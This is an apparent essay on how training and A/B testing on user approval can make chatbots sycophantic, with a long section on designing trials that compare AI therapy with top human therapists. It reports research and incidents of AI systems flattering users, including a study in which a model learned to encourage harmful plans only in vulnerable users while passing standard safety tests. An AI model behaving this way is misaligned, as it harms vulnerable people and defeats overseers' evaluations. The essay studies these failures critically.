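If 73% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the reward model should score A about 1 point higher. After learning from thousands of such choices, the model can score replies that no person has read.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Suppose a man writes that he skipped a party because nobody would have talked to him. One reply tells him that staying at home was sensible, and another asks what happened at the last party he went to. If users reward the first kind of reply more often, the model will produce more of them without being told to flatter, even for people whose anxiety keeps them at home.

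Return visits can influence the system after training. Before a full release, developers often run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people who still have the old one. Keeping the versions that do well selects for whatever users like, much as training does.

User approval is an easily recorded but flawed proxy for wellbeing. People rate advice before they have tried it, and they never see how they would have done with different advice. Return visits are also a misleading measure in therapy because patients who recover stop coming, so a chatbot that cured panic disorder in six weeks would keep fewer users than one that soothed them every evening for years.

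### When choosing the best-liked system makes people worse off

A small model shows when this matters. Suppose users' satisfaction with a system comes from only two things, the real help it gives (*H*) and its flattery (*F*). Flattery feels as good as help, but each unit of it does half a unit of harm:

$$\text{satisfaction} = H + F \qquad \text{wellbeing} = H - 0.5F$$

A system that provides 3 units of help and no flattery scores 3 on both user satisfaction and wellbeing. One that provides 2 units of help and 2 of flattery scores 4 on satisfaction and 1 on wellbeing, so users prefer it although it does them less good.

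That pair doesn't prove much, since in another pair the better-liked system might also be the better one. We need to know what happens on average across all the systems a developer might choose from. Let help and flattery vary independently between systems, with a variance of 1 for help and *v* for flattery. The covariance, which is positive if satisfaction and wellbeing tend to rise together, is then

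$$\text{Cov}(\text{satisfaction}, \text{wellbeing}) = 1 - 0.5v$$

When *v* is below 2, choosing systems by satisfaction raises wellbeing on average. When it is above 2, the same choice lowers wellbeing.

Suppose a developer builds ten versions and releases the one that users like best. If help and flattery follow bell curves, the winner will differ from the average version by these amounts:

| Variance of flattery | Satisfaction | Help | Wellbeing |
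| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.54 | +1.54 | +1.54 |
| 1 | +2.18 | +1.09 | +0.54 |
| 2 | +2.67 | +0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | +3.44 | +0.69 | −0.69 |

Satisfaction rises most in the last row, where users end up worse off. The winner also gives more real help than the average version in every row, so a company could truthfully report that its new model was more popular and more helpful.

The threshold of 2 depends on how much the systems differ in helpfulness. If helpfulness had a variance of only 0.25, flattery would start to do net harm at a variance of 0.5. User approval may therefore be a good guide while some systems are useless but become a bad one once they are all competent and differ mainly in charm.

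The threshold also depends on how harmful flattery is. If each unit of flattery lowers wellbeing by 0.1 instead of 0.5, the threshold rises to 10, and if flattery is harmless, choosing by satisfaction never lowers wellbeing. I chose 0.5 for illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure.

### Popular help before AI

Even with human therapists, client satisfaction is a weak guide to recovery. In the Dutch study by Janse and colleagues, therapists' rankings on client satisfaction and on symptom change were only weakly related. Warren Lambert, Mark Salzer and Leonard Bickman also found, in a 1998 study of children's mental health services, that families' satisfaction had little to do with measured changes in symptoms.

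The best-known dispute about patient satisfaction began in 1995, when Martin Seligman published an analysis of a survey by the American magazine *Consumer Reports*. Most readers who had seen a therapist said therapy had helped, and those who had stayed longer reported more improvement. Seligman argued that the survey captured something trials miss, because in ordinary life patients choose their therapists and stay as long as they need to.

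Critics replied that the survey had no comparison group and relied on people's memories of how bad they used to feel. Satisfied patients may also have been more likely to stay in therapy, which would make long treatment look better than it was. And satisfaction was one of the three parts of the survey's improvement score, so greater satisfaction raised the score even if symptoms hadn't changed. I think the critics were right that the survey was weak evidence that therapy had caused people's recovery, though it was good evidence that they valued their therapy.

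Psychological debriefing is a more worrying case. In the 1980s and 1990s, counsellors often met survivors of accidents and disasters within days and took them through what had happened and how they felt. Many survivors found this helpful. But randomised trials found that a single session didn't prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, and in some trials people who had it did worse. Richard Mayou, Anke Ehlers and Michael Hobbs followed road-accident victims for three years. Among those who were very distressed at the start, people who were debriefed remained distressed, while the others recovered. Most survivors get better without treatment, so many could easily credit the session for their recovery.

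The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study tested a much longer programme, begun in Massachusetts in 1939. Researchers matched boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which one would get a counsellor. The counsellors visited the boys' homes for about five years and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. When Joan McCord traced the boys about thirty years later, most of those in the programme said it had helped them. But the records showed no benefit, and on several measures, including repeat offending, alcoholism and early death, they had done worse than the boys who got no counsellor. McCord examined many outcomes, so chance may explain some of these differences, but a large benefit would have been hard to miss.

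As far as we know, these counsellors weren't flattering anyone. People can be grateful for kind attention that does them no good, so removing flattery from a chatbot wouldn't make its ratings evidence that it works.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

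The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

According to OpenAI's account of the release, the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the model. It now calls this "the wrong call" and has committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

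OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret. But long-term satisfaction can also be misleading, since the men from Cambridge and Somerville were still satisfied thirty years later.

The problem may have started before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in a *New York Times* investigation that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These users would have counted as successes in a satisfaction survey.

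### Training on the approval of a vulnerable few

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced a more extreme version of this problem the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users came to a chatbot therapist wanting to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. The model was safe at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the harmful behaviour.

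Williams and colleagues then set up the training so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

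The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the hints about vulnerability into their profiles, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in real products. The model was also tiny by today's standards. But the 2% result points to a weakness in trials that report only averages. If 2% of patients get worse by a full standard deviation and nobody else is affected, the average falls by 0.02 standard deviations. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting that would take about 39,000 patients per group. Researchers are much more likely to find such harm if they count the patients who deteriorate and check whether those patients have something in common.

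### Do users really reward flattery?

The best-known evidence that they do is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, all from posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

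In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI. One version endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. A developer choosing between the two versions by user approval would therefore have picked the one that left people less willing to repair the relationship.

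These results concern intentions after one conversation, and the comparison was with an AI that disapproved, so part of the gap may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Another team's paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less, which is consistent with this explanation.

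The same team did confirm that people like agreement. After 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

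Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted an AI. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. But after consulting it, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no AI. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the AI to push people further apart.

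An even more sycophantic version, which the researchers built, brought people's choices together less but didn't drive them apart. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. So users seem to reward agreement only up to a point. If so, satisfaction in the small model would level off and eventually fall as flattery increased, which would limit how much flattery developers select for.

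I suspect the type of problem explains part of the difference between these studies. An AI has useful information about investing, which can outweigh its bias. In a quarrel between sisters, it gets only one side's account, so it has much less to offer someone who is wrong about what happened.

People may not be able to protect themselves from sycophancy by staying alert. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research showing that users are unlikely to notice it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which labels changed what people thought of the AI but not how much it influenced them.

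### After weeks of use

A single conversation can't show whether people get used to flattery or come to depend on it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for a month. At first they found versions that sought a bond with them 11 percentage points more engaging than versions that avoided one, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Developers typically train on ratings of first impressions, which would have exaggerated how much people liked the bond-seeking versions in the long run.

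Yet attachment grew as the appeal faded. People with a bond-seeking version felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in future AI companionship. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Giving 23 people a bond-seeking version instead of a bond-avoiding one led to about one more case of this pattern. The increase in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly reflect ordinary sadness at saying goodbye. If people can want something more while liking it less, frequent return visits aren't even good evidence of satisfaction.

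Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study with 1,364 Americans, who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people around them, which seemed to account for some of their dissatisfaction. The researchers classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so another team should confirm the result. Emotional wellbeing didn't differ between the three AI groups.

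Heavy chatbot use is associated with worse outcomes, but researchers don't yet know why. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. The researchers randomised only the topic of conversation and whether people typed or talked. Participants chose how long to continue beyond the required five minutes, so people who became lonelier during the month for other reasons may have talked to the chatbot more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

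The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations in a given week that suggest heightened emotional attachment, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people, but their ratings would hardly affect ChatGPT's average rating.

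### Following advice without feeling better

People may follow an AI's advice and still not benefit. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. More than 60% followed the advice even when it had serious consequences.

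Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups had about the same wellbeing, and the range of plausible differences was narrow. People who followed the advice had improved more than people who didn't, which a company could easily present as proof that its advice works. But following advice about hobbies was associated with at least as much improvement. As with the recovery rates of Limbic's heaviest users, self-selection may explain the difference.

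One conversation is very little treatment, and most participants weren't ill, so they had little room to improve. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation might have helped equally. Two authors are affiliated with Limbic, although the null result doesn't depend on any comparison with its product. I think the trial is good evidence that whether people follow an AI's advice is a poor measure of whether they benefit from it. It is much weaker evidence about a course of AI therapy for depression.

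The month-long experiment with bond-seeking AI did test repeated conversations. Participants who talked about their feelings ended up with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics.

### What developers measure now

OpenAI has widened its tests since the GPT-4o episode. It worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write scoring guides for long conversations about sensitive subjects, and later added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for new models. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of the emotional-reliance tests, up from 50% for the previous version.

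This improves on counting thumbs-up ratings, because a reply that encourages dependence now loses points even if users love it. But the 97% comes from automated scoring of replies, so it doesn't show whether people depend less on the new model. A user may ignore a suggestion to call a friend and keep talking to the model.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. The study of bond-seeking AI, however, tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that their tendency to seek a relationship with the user had risen steadily, by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Both findings can be true because a chatbot can act like a close friend without agreeing with everything the user says.

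Reducing sycophancy also seems technically feasible. The *Science* team told Stanford University (2026) that even having a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. Whether a company reduces sycophancy will depend partly on how the change affects its ratings.

### The case for warmth

Many therapists would object that validation is part of their job. A patient who has just admitted something shameful needs to hear that the feeling makes sense before she can think about change. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found that some ChatGPT users defend the chatbot's agreeable manner as a recognised therapeutic technique, and others describe it as a lifeline in a difficult time. The alliance between therapist and patient also predicts recovery, though modestly.

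Warmth may help by keeping people in treatment. Suppose 100 people start using a blunt chatbot, and the 40 who stay long enough to benefit improve by an average of 6 points on a depression scale. With a warmer chatbot, 70 out of 100 stay and improve by 5 points. Averaged over everyone who started, the improvement is 2.4 points with the blunt chatbot and 3.5 with the warm one, so a developer who ignored satisfaction would choose the less effective product.

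These figures are invented, but dropout is a serious problem for mental health apps, so the argument deserves weight. It also changes the small model. If more helpful systems tend to be more flattering, choosing by satisfaction selects for more help along with the flattery. With a covariance of 0.5 between help and flattery, the variance of flattery can reach 2.5 instead of 2 before choosing by satisfaction does net harm.

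Purpose-built products give the argument some support. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a trial of the Flourish app, students who had the app did better over time on loneliness and belonging than students who didn't. The effects were tiny (standardised coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04), but they show that regular conversations with a friendly chatbot don't have to make people lonelier.

The argument doesn't justify agreeing with patients about everything. A therapist can tell the woman who has quarrelled with her sister that anyone would be hurt by what was said, and then ask what her sister might say about it. This accepts her feelings while testing her conclusions. A chatbot that accepts both may keep her as a user for longer, but that only helps if the extra sessions do some good.

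### Separating warmth from flattery

To find out whether warmth or endorsement affects people's judgement, researchers have to vary them separately, as Cheng and colleagues did in one experiment. They wrote replies in a friendly, human style and in a neutral, machine-like one, and in each style some replies endorsed what the user had done and others criticised it. People's judgements of who was right depended on whether the reply endorsed them, and its style had no significant effect. So a reply can be warm without distorting someone's judgement, at least if it is written for the purpose.

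It is hard to train a model to be warm without also making it sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained models on replies that had been rewritten to sound warmer with every fact unchanged, and the models still became more sycophantic and made more mistakes. Developers who want only the warmth will therefore have to check for flattery separately, because they can't assume that careful instructions will keep it out.

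A simple check is to tell the AI about a quarrel between two sisters twice, once from each sister's point of view. If it sides with whoever is telling the story, it is flattering them. A warm but honest system would sympathise with both and give them compatible advice. Conlon and Schwardmann used a similar method when they sent models the same decision with opposite leanings.

This check can detect flattery but not whether it does harm. To measure harm, researchers need to know how users are doing months later, including those who stopped using the system. Helpful warmth and harmful flattery should both raise satisfaction, but warmth should also improve later functioning, while flattery should leave people with worse relationships or more avoidance. Asking the sister would also help, since a user whose AI always agrees with her may sincerely report that the relationship is fine. Researchers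 should also record why people stopped, because usage data don't distinguish those who recovered from those who left in despair.

Large AI companies already have much of what such a study requires, because their A/B tests are randomised trials that measure approval. With users' consent, a company could send a questionnaire about symptoms and daily life to a random sample from each group six months later. About 1,600 completed questionnaires per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, if the two groups had kept using different versions and similar people had responded in each.

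## What a decisive test would require, and who could run it

That experiment would still compare one chatbot with another. To test whether an AI is better than the best therapists, researchers would also have to find very good therapists, persuade them to take part and give each one enough patients. They could do this with existing methods, but the trial would be several times larger than any that has compared AI therapy with human therapy so far.

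### Finding the therapists

The researchers would start from therapists' past results, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Suppose a group of clinics has such records for 600 therapists, with 30 patients each. If the therapist effect is 5%, the 60 with the best results should be about 0.31 standard deviations better than ordinary therapists after allowing for luck, compared with 0.39 for the 60 who are actually best.

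That 0.31 comes from a statistical model, so the researchers should check it on patients who played no part in the selection. With 30 new patients for each of the 60 therapists, they could estimate the group's average lead to within about 0.05 standard deviations. If they then dropped therapists who did poorly with the new patients, those patients would become part of the selection, and the check would need a third set.

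Waiting for new patients is slow. James, Saxon and Barkham (2024), in *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service*, studied a large service within NHS Talking Therapies. The 35 therapists with enough patients throughout the study averaged about 21 eligible patients a year, so each would need about 17 months to see 30 new ones. It would be quicker to divide existing records by date, as Wampold and Brown did, and use earlier patients to select therapists and later patients to check the selection.

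### Assigning patients and fixing the rules

The test would randomly assign patients willing to accept either treatment to the AI or the human group, and would also randomly assign each patient in the human group to a therapist. The therapists should work as they normally do, speaking with patients and using their own methods. Otherwise, the AI might outperform them only because they were typing or following an unfamiliar manual.

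A third group of patients should see 60 therapists drawn at random from the same clinics, to test whether therapists who do well in their own practice also do well in a trial. If the selected therapists did no better than the randomly drawn ones, beating them would be weak evidence of superhuman performance. With 20 patients per therapist, the comparison would almost certainly detect a true lead of 0.31.

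The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software intended to treat a disorder, usually sees a different design. Its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) describes trials with a sham or active control that matches the product in everything except its therapeutic element. For example, patients in both groups might spend equal time on similar-looking apps. This is a good test of whether the therapeutic element works, and it helps keep patients from knowing which version they have. But no therapist treats anyone in these trials, so they can't show how the product compares with one.

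Before the first patient enrols, the researchers would publish the main outcome, when they will measure it and how they will analyse it. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the agency's outside advisers wanted outcomes that go beyond the PHQ-9 and include daily functioning. The researchers could choose two main outcomes, depression as rated by an interviewer and daily functioning, and claim superiority only if the AI does better on both. This would require more patients, but it would avoid giving the AI two chances to succeed by luck.

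The interviewers shouldn't know whether a patient was treated by a human therapist or the AI. Patients can easily give this away by mentioning "my therapist" or "the app", so the researchers should ask them not to. Afterwards, the researchers should have the interviewers guess each patient's treatment. If the two groups are the same size and the interviewers guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

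The trial should follow patients for at least a year. Schuster notes that evidence on the long-term effects of AI therapy is limited and that many studies last only several weeks. An AI's lead at week 12 could later disappear if patients had learned little that they could use without the chatbot. The lead could also grow, because an AI can stay available after a therapist's last session. About half of US adults already use chatbots, so the researchers would also have to ask whether patients in the human-therapist groups had been talking to one. If a quarter of patients are likely to miss the final interview, the researchers would need to recruit 1,600 per group to end up with 1,200.

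### Why more patients can't replace more therapists

Patients of the same therapist share that therapist's strengths and weaknesses. Twenty more patients for a therapist already in the trial therefore add less information than twenty patients of a new one. With *k* therapists who treat *m* patients each, the variance of the human group's average is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{km}$$

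where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance between therapists and $\sigma_P^2$ the variance between patients of the same therapist. Adding patients shrinks only the part that contains *m*. The AI group's average has no therapist part, since the claim concerns this one system and not AI systems in general. With *n* patients, its variance is $\sigma_P^2/n$.

If the total variance is 1 and the therapist effect is 5%, then $\sigma_T^2$ is 0.05 and $\sigma_P^2$ is 0.95. For six therapists with 20 patients each and 120 patients with the AI, the variance of the difference is

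$$\frac{0.05}{6} + \frac{0.95}{120} + \frac{0.95}{120} \approx 0.024$$

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.155. As in the earlier sample-size formula, the smallest difference the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.44.

The table repeats this calculation for larger trials. The last column assumes that the selected therapists vary half as much as therapists in general, which is roughly what the model predicts when the top tenth are selected based on 30 patients each.

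| Human group | AI group | Smallest detectable difference | If selected therapists vary half as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 therapists, 20 patients each | 120 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 6 therapists, unlimited patients | Unlimited | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 20 therapists, 20 patients each | 400 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 60 therapists, 20 patients each | 1,200 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much the very best therapists differ from one another. The figures for six therapists are also slightly optimistic, because researchers have to estimate the variation between therapists from only six people. Accounting for this raises 0.44 to nearly 0.5.

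A difference of 0.44 is far too large for this purpose. An AI that far ahead of the selected therapists would be 0.75 standard deviations better than an average therapist, nearly twice the lead that the real top tenth of therapists have over the average. A trial with six therapists would therefore miss most superhuman AIs.

If researchers claimed only that the AI did better than these six therapists, they could leave the therapist part out of the formula, and the same trial could detect a difference of 0.35. But readers would take the result to apply to top therapists in general, and it wouldn't support that conclusion.

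### How much better, or how much worse

A trial would show that the AI is better than the 60 selected therapists if the 95% interval for its estimated lead lay entirely above zero. To support a claim about the real top tenth, the interval would have to lie entirely above 0.08 standard deviations, because the real top tenth should be about that much better than the selected group. For the largest trial in the table to have an 80% chance of this result, the AI's true lead over the selected therapists would have to be about 0.22 standard deviations. That would put the AI 0.53 standard deviations above an average therapist, or about 2.6 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5 points.

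A non-inferiority trial has an easier target, since the AI only has to rule out a deficit larger than the chosen margin. In the trial with 60 selected therapists, the interval extends about 0.10 on either side of the estimate, so three possible results would look like this:

| AI's estimated lead | 95% interval | Superior? | Non-inferior, margin 0.10? | Non-inferior, margin 0.30? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
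| 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.12 | −0.22 to −0.02 | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, the AI is reliably worse than the therapists but still "non-inferior" under the wider margin. Both results are correct, but a company would probably advertise only the non-inferiority.

How much a trial would prove depends on its margin. The Stockholm team used a margin of 0.30 to compare AI comments with therapists' comments. Top therapists lead ordinary therapists by 0.31, so in a trial against them, that margin would let an AI barely better than an ordinary therapist count as no worse than the best, given enough patients. A margin of 0.10 would require the AI to match at least about two thirds of that lead. But an AI exactly as good as the top therapists would then need a trial with roughly 100 of them, each treating 20 patients, to have an 80%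 chance of passing.

Carelessness can also help a treatment pass a non-inferiority trial. If therapists perform below their usual standard, patients skip sessions or the questionnaire is unreliable, the two groups look more alike. That usually hides a real advantage in a superiority trial, but here it can hide a real deficit. The group that saw ordinary therapists guards against this, because a trial that detects the selected therapists' lead over that group could evidently detect differences of that size.

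For many health services, an AI that was nearly as good as the best therapists and cost far less would be more useful than one that was slightly better and cost the same as they do. A non-inferiority trial could show that an AI was nearly as good. It couldn't support calling the AI "superhuman" unless the researchers had also planned a test for superiority and the AI passed it.

### When the product keeps changing

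A trial that enrolls patients for a year, treats them and follows them for another year takes more than two years. By then the developer may have replaced the AI several times. Researchers can freeze one version and get a clear answer about it, but that version may no longer be on sale. If they let the developer update the AI freely, the result will apply to a mixture of versions.

Speakers at the FDA's November 2025 meeting repeatedly raised the problem of evaluating systems that constantly change. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, said this is nearly impossible, especially with the FDA's limited resources. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed Therabot, thought developers should keep testing their own systems while the FDA audits the process.

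Zuckerman is right that nobody can repeat a two-year trial for each update, but a new version doesn't have to be compared with therapists again. The developer can randomise consenting users between the new version and the one tested in the trial, and check that the new one is no worse. With a margin of 0.05, this takes about 6,300 patients per version, which is realistic for a company with hundreds of thousands of users. Each new version has to be compared with the one from the trial, not the one just before it, because five updates that each make the AI worse by 0.05 would add up to 0.25, more than the whole lead in the example above.

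A trial's protocol could follow the model of the FDA's predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make and within what limits. For instance, the protocol could allow repairs to the software that detects suicidal messages but not a new underlying model.

### More hours, and people behind the machine

A therapist typically sees a patient for an hour a week, while an AI is available at any time. If patients do better with the AI, it may be because they spent more time with it. That is a real advantage, but it isn't evidence that the AI conducts therapy more skilfully. To separate the effect of availability from that of skill, researchers could give another group the same AI for only one scheduled hour a week. If the unlimited version beat the therapists and the limited one didn't, availability would be the likely reason.

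Human help can distort the comparison too. Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that staff had monitored all of Therabot's messages in near real time during its trial. In Limbic's new telephone service, clinicians review each patient's progress and can take over. A trial of such a service tests the AI and its clinicians together. That may be the safest way to start, and the FDA's advisers recommended beginning with clinician oversight and reducing it step by step. Researchers should count every intervention and report how many minutes of clinicians' time each patient needed, so that nobody mistakes the result for evidence about an AI working alone.

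### Patients who would do better with a therapist

An AI can do better than top therapists on average and still be the wrong choice for many patients. Suppose it does better by 0.2 standard deviations with the 80% of patients who are mildly or moderately ill, and worse by 0.4 with the 20% who are severely ill. Its average lead is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 standard deviations. Someone who saw only the average might send everyone to the AI, including the severely ill patients who would do better with a top therapist.

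Therapists' results differ most with severely distressed patients, so that is where the best therapists are furthest ahead of average ones. But these are also the patients developers and ethics committees may most want to exclude. The FDA's advisers asked for as few exclusions as possible, yet were more comfortable with AI for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). Both views are reasonable, and together they suggest testing the AI on mildly ill patients first, under supervision, and admitting more severe cases as evidence of safety builds up. Until then, anyone claiming superhuman performance should specify which patients the claim applies to.

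Reversals are hard to detect because each subgroup is smaller than the whole trial. If half the patients were severely ill, the trial with 60 selected therapists would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.22 between the AI's lead with those patients and its lead with the rest. If the AI were 0.10 better than the therapists with one group and 0.10 worse with the other, the trial would miss the reversal about 30% of the time. Researchers should also choose the subgroups in advance, because testing enough of them will produce a reversal by chance.

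Random assignment also excludes people who would never see a therapist and people who refuse to talk to a machine, because they could be assigned to the treatment they reject. The best treatment for them may be whichever one they will accept.

### Deterioration and rare harm

By a commonly cited estimate, 5% to 10% of adults finish therapy in a worse state than they started. Some would have worsened anyway, so the figure doesn't measure harm done by therapists. Therapists are also poor at predicting which clients will get worse. When Corinne Hannan and colleagues asked them to do so in a 2005 study, they missed nearly all of those who did. A statistical rule based on clients' questionnaire scores did much better. An AI that collected scores and applied such a rule might detect trouble earlier than a good therapist, but it would still have to respond in a way that helped the client.

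Researchers who test software often don't check for harm. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024), which covers mental health apps of all kinds, found that only 55 of 171 trials reported adverse events. Across 13 groups of app users, 6.7% deteriorated. This looks similar to the estimate for therapy, but the patients and definitions differ, so comparing the figures can't establish which is safer. A randomised trial could, and with 1,200 patients per group it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deterioration from 5% to about 8%, ignoring differences between therapists.

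Rare harms, such as a suicide attempt after a chatbot's reply, are much harder to rule out. Suppose a trial has as many users as Therabot's, 106, and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{106} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.028$$

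Up to 2.8% of users could be at risk even though no cases occurred in the trial, which would be up to 28,000 people in a million. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 this way takes about 3,000 users without a single case.

Some depressed people attempt suicide whatever treatment they get, though, so cases will occur in any trial that large, and the researchers will have to compare rates between groups. If a harm normally affects 1 patient in 1,000, detecting a doubling takes about 23,500 patients per group. No psychotherapy trial is likely to enroll that many, so evidence about rare harm has to come mainly from monitoring after release.

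*Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (Reiter, 2026) identifies three sources of data on real harm: incident reports, clinical trials and records from health providers. Incident reports can reveal unforeseen dangers, but we can't calculate a rate of harm without knowing how many people used the chatbot safely. Health providers' records cover only the people who come to them. Speakers on a panel described in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* agreed that chatbots are probably harming people and that nobody can yet measure how many.

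According to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health), researchers tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations, using 30 user profiles that included depression and psychosis. They found that the chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns of thinking. This is a good reason to repair the chatbots, but it doesn't estimate how often real users come to harm, because the researchers chose the profiles to provoke failures.

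The FDA's advisers also wanted developers to measure false negatives, the cases in which a system misses a sign of danger. To count them, a human has to read conversations the software didn't flag. If staff read only flagged messages, a trial may look reassuring because the software missed the worst messages.

### Who has the patients, and who has the motive

Developers have the users, the money and control over the model. Limbic's software has supported 850,000 patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. A company can very quickly randomise its users between two versions of its product, but it usually lacks a large group of therapists with years of recorded results. It also has good commercial reasons not to look for them, since beating six ordinary therapists costs far less than beating the best and brings nearly as much publicity.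 A company that believes its AI is superhuman could still pay for the trial, provided someone else selects the therapists and analyses the results.

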